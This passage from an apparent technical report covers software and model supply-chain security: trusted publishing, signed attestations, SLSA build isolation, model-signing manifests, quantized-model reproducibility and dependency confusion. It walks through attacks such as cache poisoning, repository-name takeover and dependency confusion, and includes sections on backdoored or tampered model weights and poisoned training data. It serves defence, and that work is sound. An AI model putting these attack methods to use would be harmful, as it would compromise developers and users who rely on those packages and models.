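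Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with the same kind of identity token that Fulcio accepts. A maintainer records once in the registry that the workflow release.yml in example-ai/fastload may publish fastload. On each release, GitHub gives the running workflow an identity token, and the registry compares it with that record. If they match, the registry returns an upload credential that expires within minutes. PyPI introduced the method in 2023 and npm in July 2025.

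Trusted publishing removes the need for a password that a thief could steal. However, code that gets into the workflow can request an identity token just as the legitimate steps do. Some projects also kept their old tokens. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted-publishing configuration per package, so maintainers with separate workflows for stable and test versions had to find workarounds or keep a long-lived token for the others, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Trusted publishing does little to protect a project that still has such a token, because a thief can use the token instead.

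Trusted publishing and signing are separate steps, but registries have combined them. npm automatically adds a provenance attestation to a release made through trusted publishing unless the maintainer turns this off, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). PyPI accepts attestations signed with trusted publishers' identities and allows each file at most one publish attestation and one provenance attestation.

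### One attestation, field by field

PEP 740 defines the contents of a PyPI attestation. For the file fastload-2.1.0.tar.gz it would contain the following:

| Field | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version: 1 | The verifier must use P-256 signatures and SHA-256 hashes | Whether those algorithms are still secure |
| Certificate | Fulcio accepted a token for the workflow release.yml in example-ai/fastload | Whether the maintainers controlled the workflow at the time |
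| Log entries, each with a time and an inclusion proof | The signature existed by that time, and anyone can inspect the entry | Whether anyone has |
| Subject name: fastload-2.1.0.tar.gz | The signer meant the file to have this name and version | Whether a newer version exists |
| Subject digest: a SHA-256 hash | The attestation concerns exactly these bytes | What the bytes do when they run |
| Predicate type | Whether this is a publish or a provenance attestation | Whether the claim is true |
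| Predicate | In a provenance attestation, the source and build that the platform recorded; in a publish attestation, nothing | Whether the source code was sound |
| Signature | The holder of the throwaway key signed this exact statement | Whether the holder should have |

The signed statement has to include both the file's name and its hash. If the signature covered only the hash, someone running a mirror could take an old version with a known security hole, rename it fastload-2.1.0.tar.gz and serve it with the old version's valid attestation. When the statement includes the name, the check fails because the new filename doesn't match the signed one.

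PEP 740 is less strict about the log entries than about the rest. It recommends that an attestation include a signed time and lets verifiers decide whether to check the log. A verifier that skips this check can't tell whether someone used the throwaway key within its ten-minute lifetime or a year later, so the time limit loses most of its value.

PyPI also serves a publisher record with the attestation, listing the repository's owner and name and the workflow's filename. The record is a convenient source for the expected identity, but it comes from PyPI and the workflow's signature does not cover it. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves users trusting PyPI as much as before, since a dishonest registry that can alter a package can also alter or omit its attestations. If it omits them, the release looks like the many others that never had any.

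A team can reduce this dependence by recording a project's identity when it first installs the package and refusing any later release with a different identity or no attestation. The team still has to trust the first installation, and someone has to update the record when a project really moves. PyPI verifies each attestation at upload and rejects the upload if one fails. PEP 740 sets no rule about whether installers such as pip should check again.

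### Build Levels 2 and 3

A provenance attestation is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. SLSA's Build Levels grade that system. Level 1 requires that provenance exist. At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and signs the provenance, so a developer can't simply write the record on a laptop. Level 3 adds isolation. SLSA gives three rules for it:

- One build must not be able to plant false files in a cache that another build uses.
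- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, including the key that signs provenance.
- One build must not be able to influence the environment of the next.

The rule about caches helps keep strangers from tampering with a release. A cache is a store of downloaded or half-finished files that jobs keep so that later jobs run faster. Suppose fastload's tests run automatically on any change that a stranger proposes, and share a cache with the release workflow. The stranger's change writes a doctored tool into the cache. The next release runs the tool, which copies the identity token from memory and can then obtain a certificate and sign malware as fastload. Attackers used this method against the JavaScript project TanStack in May 2026, and their packages carried valid attestations.

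npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2. That is enough to stop some attacks. Someone who registers an impostor package can't produce provenance from the real project's repository, so an installer that insists on it would refuse the impostor. The protection ends where an attacker can get code into the real build. As SLSA puts the difference, users at Level 2 trust every developer who can influence the build, while users at Level 3 trust the platform.

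On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by running its build through a shared workflow written outside the project. This separates the signing identity from the project's own build steps, but whoever controls the shared workflow could compromise every project that uses it.

Isolating the build does not protect against malicious source code. If a maintainer approves a backdoor, a Level 3 platform will build it and record the commit that contains it. SLSA also does not assess whether a workflow gives strangers' code too many permissions, which is how the TanStack attack began. As a further defence, SLSA suggests independent rebuilders, which are other organisations that build the same source on their own machines, so a poisoned cache at the original project does not affect their builds. Users may also be able to compare the two builds of a library like fastload, but they cannot do this for a trained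 model because nobody can repeat the training exactly.

### Dependence on a few companies and one algorithm

In the fastload example, GitHub stores the source code, runs the build and issues the identity token. It also owns npm. An attacker with enough control over GitHub could change any of these, and the attestation would still match the rest. The public logs would contain the false entry, but the maintainers would have to recognise it among their real ones.

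Dependence on GitHub and the public Sigstore is partly a choice. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) describes the general pattern as replacing developer-managed keys with short-lived credentials from outside identity and certificate services. A company can run those services itself, for instance with its own certificate software, so that its internal releases do not depend on GitHub or the public Sigstore. For open-source projects, the public service is the realistic option, and most of them already depend on GitHub in other ways.

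The suspected weakness in 256-bit curves is a more urgent concern. Sigstore's developers originally wrote P-256 and SHA-256 into the whole system because attackers have often exploited systems that let them choose a weak algorithm. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (January 2026) describes two years of work to relax this restriction. Fulcio and Rekor can now accept other algorithms, and Cosign's users can choose one for their throwaway keys. But version 1 of PyPI's attestations permits only P-256, so a change requires a new version of the format, which every verifier would have to support.

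Throwaway keys offer little protection if P-256 is broken, because the public key stays permanently in a certificate in a public log. To reuse an expired certificate, an attacker would also need a false timestamp from the log, and could forge one if the log's own key uses a weak curve. The log's Merkle tree depends only on SHA-256, so monitors who saved a root before the weakness became known could still prove which entries the log already contained, but this doesn't help a user who checks only the log's signature.

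### Names that change hands

An identity in these systems is a name, which can be too broad or can pass to someone else. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) examines a case in which the name was too broad. In June 2026, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages were found to contain a worm that stole credentials. npm's trusted publishing accepted the upload because it tied permission to a workflow's filename on any branch (a parallel version of the code), so the attacker could use a throwaway branch instead of the protected main one. The provenance named that branch accurately, but nobody checked it. A verifier that required the identity to include the main branch or a release tag would have refused the packages.

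A name can pass to a new owner when the old one gives it up. Whoever buys an expired domain can receive email sent to its addresses, and may then be able to log in as the previous owner. When a maintainer renames, transfers or deletes a GitHub repository, someone else may be able to claim the old name. In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed that this had left more than 1,500 npm packages open to takeover.

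The attack let someone upload to another project's package without stealing a password. Suppose fastload's maintainers also have an npm package. They register the repository example-ai/fastload as its trusted publisher, but rename their organisation before publishing anything from it. An attacker claims the name example-ai, creates a repository called fastload and adds a workflow file called release.yml. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a token for example-ai/fastload, which is now the attacker's repository. The name matches npm's record, so npm returns an upload credential for the maintainers' package.

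GitHub gives every repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in its tokens. Checking them would have revealed the switch. Bloom's Golan Myers explains in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) that npm relied on the name at least until the first successful release from the repository. So only configurations that had never published were exposed. The publisher record in PEP 740's example includes the owner's number as well as the name, so a registry can detect when a stranger has taken over an account name.

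Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and repositories. The test release received a valid provenance attestation naming the attacking repository. That repository had the expected name, so a user who compared names would have accepted the release.

This experiment is good evidence that the attack worked. The figure of 1,500 measures exposure, and Myers does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw. GitHub already prevents others from taking the name of a repository that had more than 100 clones in the week before its owner's account was renamed or deleted. Bloom says it counted only names that an attacker could claim. Together the packages had more than a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, but even an obscure package can do damage through its installation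 script.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. On 2 October GitHub announced that new trusted-publishing configurations would expire after 48 hours unless the project used them to publish a release. The first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity, so a later owner of the repository's name can't use it. npm also stopped accepting tokens from workflows that start when someone comments on an issue, which strangers can do in most public repositories. GitHub's statement to Zorz does not make clear whether configurations used to publish before the change were also tied to the repository's permanent identity.

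## Signed model files: design, cost and measured gaps

A Python package usually reaches its user as a single file, so one hash and one signature cover it. A model is a folder of files, and its weights work as intended only with the configuration and tokenizer from the same release.

Signing each file separately would not stop someone from mixing files from different releases. Suppose a publisher releases version 2 of a model to correct a faulty chat template. Someone who runs a mirror could serve the new weights with the old tokenizer files, which contain the faulty template. Every file would carry a valid signature from the publisher, although the publisher never released that combination. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends one signature over a list of all the files.

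### The OpenSSF format

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, works this way. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe what a signature file contains. The signing program hashes every file in the folder and writes the names and hashes into a list called a manifest:

M = (name 1, H(file 1)), (name 2, H(file 2)), …, (name n, H(file n))

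It then signs the manifest instead of the files themselves:

s = Sign(secret key, H(M))

The program puts the manifest and the signature into a standard wrapper, called an envelope. It adds what a verifier will need, such as the signer's certificate, and saves everything as one small file beside the model. A separate file works with every model format. Storing the signature inside the model would mean changing each format, and new ones keep appearing.

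CoSAI gives reasons for hashing each file individually. A computer can hash several files at once. Repositories often hold the same weights in two formats, such as safetensors and pickle, and a user who downloads only one format can check just those files. For an extremely large file, the manifest can list hashes of its parts.

OMS lets publishers choose what kind of key to sign with. If the publisher signs with a bare key, users must already have the matching public key. If it signs with a certificate, users need the root certificate of the authority that issued it, which may be the publisher's own. A self-signed certificate is little more than a bare key with a name attached, so users have to obtain it just as carefully. With keyless signing, where a login or workflow identity replaces the lasting key, users need to know the expected identity and the service that confirms it.

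Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, recommends keyless signing by default, partly because colleagues could find an insider's rogue model in the public log.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Example Models releases a small model in four files: config.json, tokenizer.json, weights-1.safetensors and weights-2.safetensors. It signs them with the keyless identity release@example-models.com, which the company's own login service verifies.

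A user downloads the folder and the signature file, then runs the verification command with that identity and login service. The program checks the signature on the manifest and compares the signer with the expected one. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. It accepts the model only if everything matches.

| What happened after signing | Signature and signer | Files against manifest | Result |
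|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid, expected signer | All four match | Accept |
| An attacker edits tokenizer.json | Valid, expected signer | tokenizer.json has the wrong hash | Reject |
| An attacker adds loader.py | Valid, expected signer | loader.py is not on the list | Reject |
| An attacker edits tokenizer.json and its hash in the manifest | Invalid | Not reached | Reject |
| An attacker edits tokenizer.json and signs a new manifest | Valid, but a different signer | All four match | Reject |

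Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that weakens the check for added files by making the program ignore any file not listed in the manifest. This helps when other tools have left caches or notes in the folder, but the program would also accept the folder with loader.py in it, and the next program to open the folder might run that file.

A publisher can create the same gap by leaving files out of the manifest. The re-upload attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* relies on this gap. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user checks all of it when running the model.

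In the table's last row, only the signer's identity reveals the attack.

### The fake OpenAI repository

The expected identity has to come from somewhere other than the download. A May 2026 case, described in HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), shows why. A repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, copying its description almost word for word and linking to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, which used a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity` to fetch password-stealing malware and then installed it on Windows computers.

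The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people ran the malware. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

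The attackers could have signed this repository from a free account and put a verification command containing their own identity in the description. A careful user who ran that command would have seen the check succeed.

A user who took the expected identity from OpenAI's own website, or from a record of an earlier release, would have seen the signature check fail. This check works only if the real publisher signs its models and says which identity it uses. Otherwise the user can only compare account names, and a stranger may have taken over even a correct name after its owner gave it up.

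### Who signs models

NVIDIA has the most complete signing programme of the large publishers. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge.

NIM, NVIDIA's line of ready-made containers, compares checksums automatically but leaves the user to check a model's signature, which takes several steps. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the user finds a 64-character profile number, looks up the matching model version inside the container, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then runs the verification command.

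On a first download, both the certificate and the model come from NVIDIA's servers, so the user relies on the same company's systems for both, much as with a checksum posted beside a file. A user who saved the certificate earlier can detect a later break-in.

The catalogue also includes other companies' models, and NVIDIA's example is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on it shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the weights are the ones Meta released.

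IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. IBM's *Signature verification* gives the expected signer as Granite.Preview@ibm.com, authenticated by IBM's own login service. Checking the login service matters because a different one could issue a token containing the same email address. IBM publishes both details on its own website, so someone who downloads Granite from Hugging Face can get them from a separate source.

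Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tested a design that requires no extra work from publishers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle vouches for the uploader's account, obtains a short-lived certificate and signs the model during upload. Kaggle then verifies the signature and displays the result. However, an intruder who controlled Kaggle could sign as any of its users. The signature also wouldn't reveal changes made between training and upload, because Kaggle signs the model as it arrives.

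The evidence about Hugging Face is indirect, but it suggests that signing is rare there. Sigstore designed its tool so that Hugging Face and Kaggle could build it in, but presented this only as a possibility. In August 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* still described signatures over whole releases as rare on open model hubs. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign individual changes to a repository with a PGP key, but users must then find out whose key it is. Users cannot safely assume that Hugging Face has checked an OMS signature on a model.

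Few systems require a signature before they run a model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers had begun to sign models but that checking signatures at download was still manual. (Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers on many machines.) The closest thing to automatic enforcement was a tool that Sigstore introduced in *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*. It adds a verification step before a container starts, but only for containers that an administrator has labelled.

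### The cost of hashing

OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature every time someone uses the model: when it reaches a hub, when a team picks it for an application, and when it becomes the starting point for another model. Checking the signature takes milliseconds, but hashing the weights is slower because the program has to read every byte.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi tested their system on a workstation with a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO processor and an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. Their models ranged from ResNet152, an image classifier with 60 million parameters and 270 megabytes of weights, to GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and 8.6 gigabytes of weights. Hashing GPT2-XL on the main processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function.

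The system hashes the weights on the graphics card instead. It splits them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The best version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the main processor, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL using the SHA3 hash function. If that was also the case that took 26 seconds, the time fell to about a tenth of a second.

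The gain was much smaller with SHA-256, the function that OMS signatures typically use, because modern processors have special instructions for it. On the same card, the gain ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across versions of the system. The comparison also favours the graphics card because the baseline hashed the whole model as one stream, whereas OMS can hash a model's files in parallel.

At the slowest rate in these tests, about 330 megabytes per second, hashing a 100-gigabyte model would take five minutes. Downloading the same model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than 13 minutes. Hashing therefore adds modestly to the time of a first download. It matters more for a service that starts new copies of a model many times a day, because every extra minute delays its response to demand.

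Spoczynski and Melara (2025) address this second situation in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They estimate that hashing 100 gigabytes with SHA-256 can take several minutes on an ordinary processor and would take seconds on a graphics processor, but they give no timings from a named machine. Their other figures don't quite agree with this estimate. They expect 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each to take 50 to 100 hours on an ordinary processor, which implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second. At that speed, 100 gigabytes would take only 36 to 72 seconds.

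Hashing on the graphics card also improves security. If the main processor checks the weights and then copies them to the card, an attacker with privileged access to the machine can change them after the check. Spoczynski and Melara propose checking the weights where the model will run, inside a protected area of the hardware, but their full design depends on processor features that were not yet available. *Sentry* already checks weights in the card's memory. Its digest covers only the weights, so the tokenizer and configuration files need a separate check.

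### Quantized models

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files its developer released. A quantized copy stores the model's weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine. A typical 4-bit copy takes up about a third of the space of the 16-bit original. Volunteers make many of these copies and upload them to Hugging Face in GGUF, a format that the popular programs llama.cpp and Ollama can run. Attackers have noticed the demand. Of six other malicious repositories that HiddenLayer linked to the fake OpenAI model, five had "GGUF" in their names.

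Quantizing changes nearly every byte of the weights, so the developer's signature no longer applies. A user could still connect the copy to the original by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested how often this is possible. They describe the conversion as a function:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantized file and W is the full-precision weights. θ is the recipe, which sets the precision for each tensor (a block of related weights). C is calibration data that records which weights matter most, M is the tokenizer and other small parts, and E is the environment: the version of the conversion program, how it was compiled, and the type of processor. If W, θ, C, M or E differs, the hash of Q may differ too.

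In August 2026 Liu and Tsai studied the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai read the header of one representative file from each repository and searched the model card, the page on which the publisher describes the model, to see whether the publisher had disclosed enough for someone else to reproduce the file bit for bit.

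None of the 198 passed. The source weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but no publisher had recorded the full environment. Nineteen model cards listed the llama.cpp release, and none listed the compiler or processor type.

The zero result is partly a matter of definition, because GGUF has no field for the environment, so no file could have passed on its header alone. It measures what publishers write down, not what a determined outsider could reproduce by guessing.

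Liu and Tsai therefore tried to reproduce eight files themselves. They picked four repositories of Alibaba's Qwen models from one prolific publisher, bartowski. They took two files from each repository, one with about 4 bits per weight (Q4_K_M) and one with about 8 (Q8_0). They began with only what the model card disclosed and then supplied two missing settings. Each entry in the table gives the number of files they reproduced exactly.

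| Files | Model card alone | Both settings, x86 processor | Both settings, ARM processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The first missing setting was the full quantization recipe. The cards listed "Q4_K_M", but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than that preset would. The recipe is in the header of the finished file, so a verifier can copy it. Of the 23 quantized versions the publisher offered for the smallest model, the researchers reproduced none from the named type alone and all 23 with the recipe.

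The second setting controls rounding. Many processors can calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, or in two steps and round twice. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. In two steps, the machine rounds this to 5.61 and gets 0.01. In one step, it gets 0.0088.

Such differences are tiny, but they can change the output of the conversion program. The program divides the weights into small blocks and tries several scales for each, keeping the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, the rounding can determine which one it keeps, and a different scale changes the stored numbers for the whole block. On the x86 machine, the default rounding setting already matched the publisher's, so only the recipe was missing. On the ARM machine, the researchers had to change the rounding setting as well.

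None of six configurations exactly reproduced the publisher's 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B, and the best matched 170 of its 339 tensors. The publisher had made the copy with an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts to the exact processor it is compiled on. On the ARM machine, two 8-bit files differed in a single tensor, where different stored codes represented the same zeros.

The calibration data was another obstacle because a verifier needs the publisher's exact file. When Liu and Tsai recomputed the data for one model from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized file.

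Much of this would be easy to fix for new files. When the researchers turned off one-step rounding in a recent llama.cpp release, an x86 and an ARM machine produced identical files for all four types they compared. The change did not measurably reduce the quality of the one model they checked. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this the default. The trial was small and covered one publisher, so the success rate of seven in eight may not hold for other publishers' files or other conversion programs.

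### Why the quantizer's signature is not enough

The person who quantized the model could sign the result. The signature would show who made the copy, but not that it is faithful to the original.

Suppose Alibaba signs a Qwen model and a volunteer called Dana publishes a quantized copy with her own signature. If Dana inserts a backdoor during the conversion, she can sign the harmful file as easily as an honest one. Both signatures would pass a user's check, but each covers only its own file, and neither proves that the quantized copy came from Alibaba's model.

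Liu and Tsai propose that Dana sign a list of everything she used: the recipe, the environment, the small files, and the hashes of the source weights and calibration file. Independent rebuilders could then repeat the conversion and publish whether their hash matched hers. Ordinary users would only have to look up the result. Volunteers rebuild Debian's packages in a similar way, and more than 96% of the packages now come out identical.

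Accepting small differences instead of requiring an exact rebuild can leave room for tampering. Liu and Tsai tested this approach on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Honest conversions on different machines varied enough that a verifier who didn't know the environment had to tolerate changes to almost 0.2% of the weights, which allowed about two million small, evenly scattered edits. A targeted attack needed far fewer. By slightly changing the weights for a single word, Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The attack failed on another of their three test prompts, but one success shows that the tests can't guarantee detection.

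Rebuilding a random sample of the file would not help much either. Llama.cpp stores these weights in groups of 256, and the entry for one word in this model fills six groups. If a verifier rebuilds a fraction f of the groups, the chance of including at least one of those six is about 1 − (1 − f)^6. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to rebuild 39% of the model.

Exact rebuilding shows only that Dana converted the original honestly. If the original is harmful, the rebuilt file will match Dana's and be just as harmful. Researchers have built full-precision models that behave normally until someone quantizes them. An honest volunteer who converted one would activate the attack without knowing it.

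### Signed claims about training

A manifest of hashes gives no evidence of how the publisher trained the model. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that publishers should also sign statements about the training. It warns that a developer may train a model with a vulnerable version of a framework, or on poisoned or restricted data, and that users of the finished model have no way to tell. The paper proposes that publishers use Sigstore to sign their models and to prove properties of their training datasets.

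CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's provenance from claims about its properties. A provenance claim has the form "identity A states that process P produced model X from inputs I". A property claim might give the model's score on a particular test.

Suppose researchers discover that a widely used dataset contained poisoned examples for three weeks in March, and a company that runs forty open models wants to know which of them used that version. If the publishers had issued signed statements containing the hash of each training dataset, the company could search them and find the affected models in minutes. Without those statements, it would have to write to forty publishers and hope that they had kept records. The same search would work for a framework version with a known flaw.

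Signed dataset hashes would also expose one known attack. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images or text. Carlini and colleagues, whose work *Sentry* cites, showed that an attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and change what it serves. If the publisher had signed hashes of the original content, a training team that checked them would notice the replacement.

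These claims depend on the publisher's honesty and knowledge. A publisher can sign a false statement, and an outsider cannot check it by repeating the training. CoSAI relies on reputation instead, because users who catch a publisher in a false claim can stop trusting its later ones. That may deter a large company, but it has little effect on an attacker who opens a new account for each model. An honest publisher can also be mistaken, for example by signing the correct hash of a dataset that someone poisoned before the publisher obtained it.

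For the same reason, a valid signature cannot rule out a backdoor added before signing. If training on poisoned data has made the model misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, that behaviour is part of the weights, and the signature protects those weights from alteration.

The sooner a finished model is signed, the less time someone has to tamper with it unnoticed. CoSAI recommends signing once at the end of training and again at publication, so that any change an insider makes between the two would show up as a mismatch. Neither signature would reveal an insider's interference with the training itself, because both are made afterwards. In 2024, for example, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, dismissed an intern for sabotaging the training of one of its models.

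## Private registries and the experiments that misled them

A signature helps a user judge a component after downloading it. Many organisations also want to limit which components can be downloaded, so they run a private registry and make developers' computers and build servers install from it instead of from PyPI, npm or Hugging Face. Private registries work in at least four ways, and each stops different attacks.

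### Four arrangements

A caching proxy fetches a package from the public registry the first time someone asks for it, keeps a copy and gives that copy to everyone who asks later. This saves bandwidth and keeps builds running when the public registry is down. The proxy doesn't screen packages, so a developer who mistypes a name still gets the typosquatter's package.

A registry with an approved list serves only the packages, and preferably only the exact versions, that a reviewer or an automatic rule has approved.

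Some organisations compile packages from source code themselves, or pay a supplier to do it, rather than accept the publishers' finished packages. Google announced a service of this kind, Assured Open Source Software, in 2022.

An offline mirror serves a network with no internet connection. Staff copy packages and models from a connected machine and carry them across on a disk.

| Arrangement | Who decides what enters | What still comes from outside |
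|---|---|---|
| Caching proxy | Anyone who requests a package | Every package, as its publisher built it |
| Approved list | A reviewer or an automatic rule | The approved packages, as their publishers built them |
| Rebuilt packages | The team or supplier that builds them | The source code and the tools that compile it |
| Offline mirror | Whoever prepares and imports the disk | Everything on the disk, but nothing between transfers |

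Rebuilding protects against stolen upload credentials and hijacked build workflows, because the organisation never uses the file the attacker published. It does not protect against harmful source code. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes how a trusted contributor to XZ Utils, a compression library, hid a backdoor's payload in test files and activated it through small changes to the build scripts. Several Linux distributions compiled the library themselves and so built the backdoor into their own test versions.

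Enyedi proposes a stricter approved list. Human reviewers would certify each module and record its provenance, and AI coding tools could assemble programs only from certified modules. The design is untested, and Enyedi lists certification at scale as an open problem. The 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus studied would together need 11,508 certified packages, and each package would need a new review whenever it changed.

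### A private 1.4.0 against a public 99.0

Suppose Example Models keeps an internal library called exm-tokens, now at version 1.4.0, on its private registry. An outsider sees the name in a file the company published by accident. Nobody has registered exm-tokens on PyPI, so the outsider registers it and uploads malware as version 99.0.

A developer at the company installs exm-tokens with pip, Python's standard installer, and uses the option `--extra-index-url` to add the company's registry to PyPI. pip finds both packages, treats them as versions of the same project and takes the newer one:

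chosen version = max(1.4.0, 99.0) = 99.0

This attack is called dependency confusion. The private package is still in the company's registry, unaltered, and the outsider has not broken into the registry or stolen a password.

The company could prevent this in several ways. In each row below, the developer asks for exm-tokens without naming a version.

| Set-up | What the installer can choose | Result |
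|---|---|---|
| PyPI and the company's registry, highest version wins | 1.4.0 or 99.0 | Impostor |
| Only the company's registry, which holds its own and approved packages | 1.4.0 | Private package |
| Only the company's registry, which merges in all of PyPI by version | 1.4.0 or 99.0 | Impostor |
| exm-tokens fixed to the company's registry | 1.4.0 | Private package |
| Company registered the name on PyPI first, with an empty version 0.0.1 | 1.4.0 or 0.0.1 | Private package |
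| Lock file made before the attack | The file with the recorded hash | Private package |
| Lock file made after the attack, under the first set-up | 99.0 | Impostor, every time |

A single registry is the simplest fix, but it works only if the server gives internal names priority when it combines them with public ones. Otherwise the same error that occurred in pip occurs on the server, where the developer can't see it.

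Restricting a package to one registry takes a line of configuration, which someone has to remember to add for each new internal library. Reserving the package's name on public registries protects even badly configured machines, but the company has to do this on every public registry its installers use, which reveals its internal names. The placeholder also needs a low version number so that installers don't select it over the real package.

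A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package in a project. The tool writes it when a developer first chooses compatible versions. Later installations accept a file only if its hash matches the recorded one, so if someone serves the impostor instead, the installation stops with an error. A version number without a hash gives less protection, because the outsider can publish a package with the same number. But if the impostor is served while the lock file is being created or updated, the tool can record the impostor's hash, and later installations will accept it.

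### The defaults in pip and uv

pip still behaves as in the example. PyPA's *pip install*, the documentation from the group that maintains it, explains that pip checks all the configured locations without any priority and selects the best version. Python's *PEP 766* calls this "version priority" and points out that it gives users no way to prefer a more trusted registry to a less trusted one.

Proposals to change this have moved slowly. PEP 708, another proposal from the Python community, would have registries declare when they host the same project as another registry. One condition for its approval is a working version in pip that is off by default. *Implement --index-strategy to mitigate dependency confusion (#8606)* (Ashutosh0x, 2026) would add an option that makes pip stop at the first registry with a match, but the present behaviour would remain the default.

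uv, the newer installer in vLLM's guide, is safer by default. According to Astral's *Package indexes*, its maker's documentation, uv stops at the first registry that has the package and considers only the versions there. It asks PyPI last. In the example, uv would find exm-tokens on the company's registry and never see version 99.0. A user can restore something close to pip's rule with a setting that Astral named `unsafe-best-match`.

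uv's default protects only names that the company's registry actually holds. If a colleague deletes exm-tokens, the registry answers "not found", and uv goes on to PyPI, where the impostor is waiting. A refused password is different: uv treats it as a reason to stop.

This precaution fails with some registries. Astral warns that GitLab, among others, forwards requests that lack a password to a public registry such as PyPI. A build server that has lost its password could therefore request exm-tokens from the company's own address and receive the public package. Setting `authenticate = "always"` makes uv stop if it has no password to send.

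### Birsan's test and the attack on PyTorch

In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan revealed that dependency confusion worked on some of the largest technology companies. The Daily Swig's *Bug hunter rewarded with $130k payout for ‘dependency confusion’ vulnerability* describes how he began with a file meant for internal use at PayPal, which listed several packages that did not exist on npm. Birsan uploaded his own packages under those names and under other private names he found on GitHub, package-hosting sites and forums. During installation, each package ran a script that sent him basic details of the machine through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, which was less likely to attract attention than an ordinary upload.

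He repeated the test with Python and Ruby packages and got into more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Tesla and Netflix. Most had over 1,000 employees, probably because large companies write more internal libraries. The causes ranged from a single developer's mistake to misconfigured build servers. The results show that skilled engineering departments had missed the problem, but 35 is not a failure rate because it leaves out companies whose installers ignored his packages.

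Microsoft, which paid Birsan $40,000, advised customers to make sure that nobody could publish packages under their private package names on public registries, or to use a single feed that combines public and private packages safely. There was no central patch. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in an industry catalogue of attacks, attributes the problem to how package managers were configured and records that companies fixed it one repository or one build at a time. Copycats moved faster than these fixes, and The Daily Swig's *Novel supply chain attack detected in the wild* reported an attack on another company, Qentinel, within days.

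Twenty-two months later, in December 2022, the same weakness affected PyTorch, a central machine-learning project. PyTorch publishes experimental "nightly" builds on its own package index. These builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which existed only on that index until someone registered the same name on PyPI. According to PyTorch, people who installed the Linux nightly with pip between 25 and 30 December got the fake package from PyPI. PyTorch's maintainers learned of the problem on the afternoon of the 30th.

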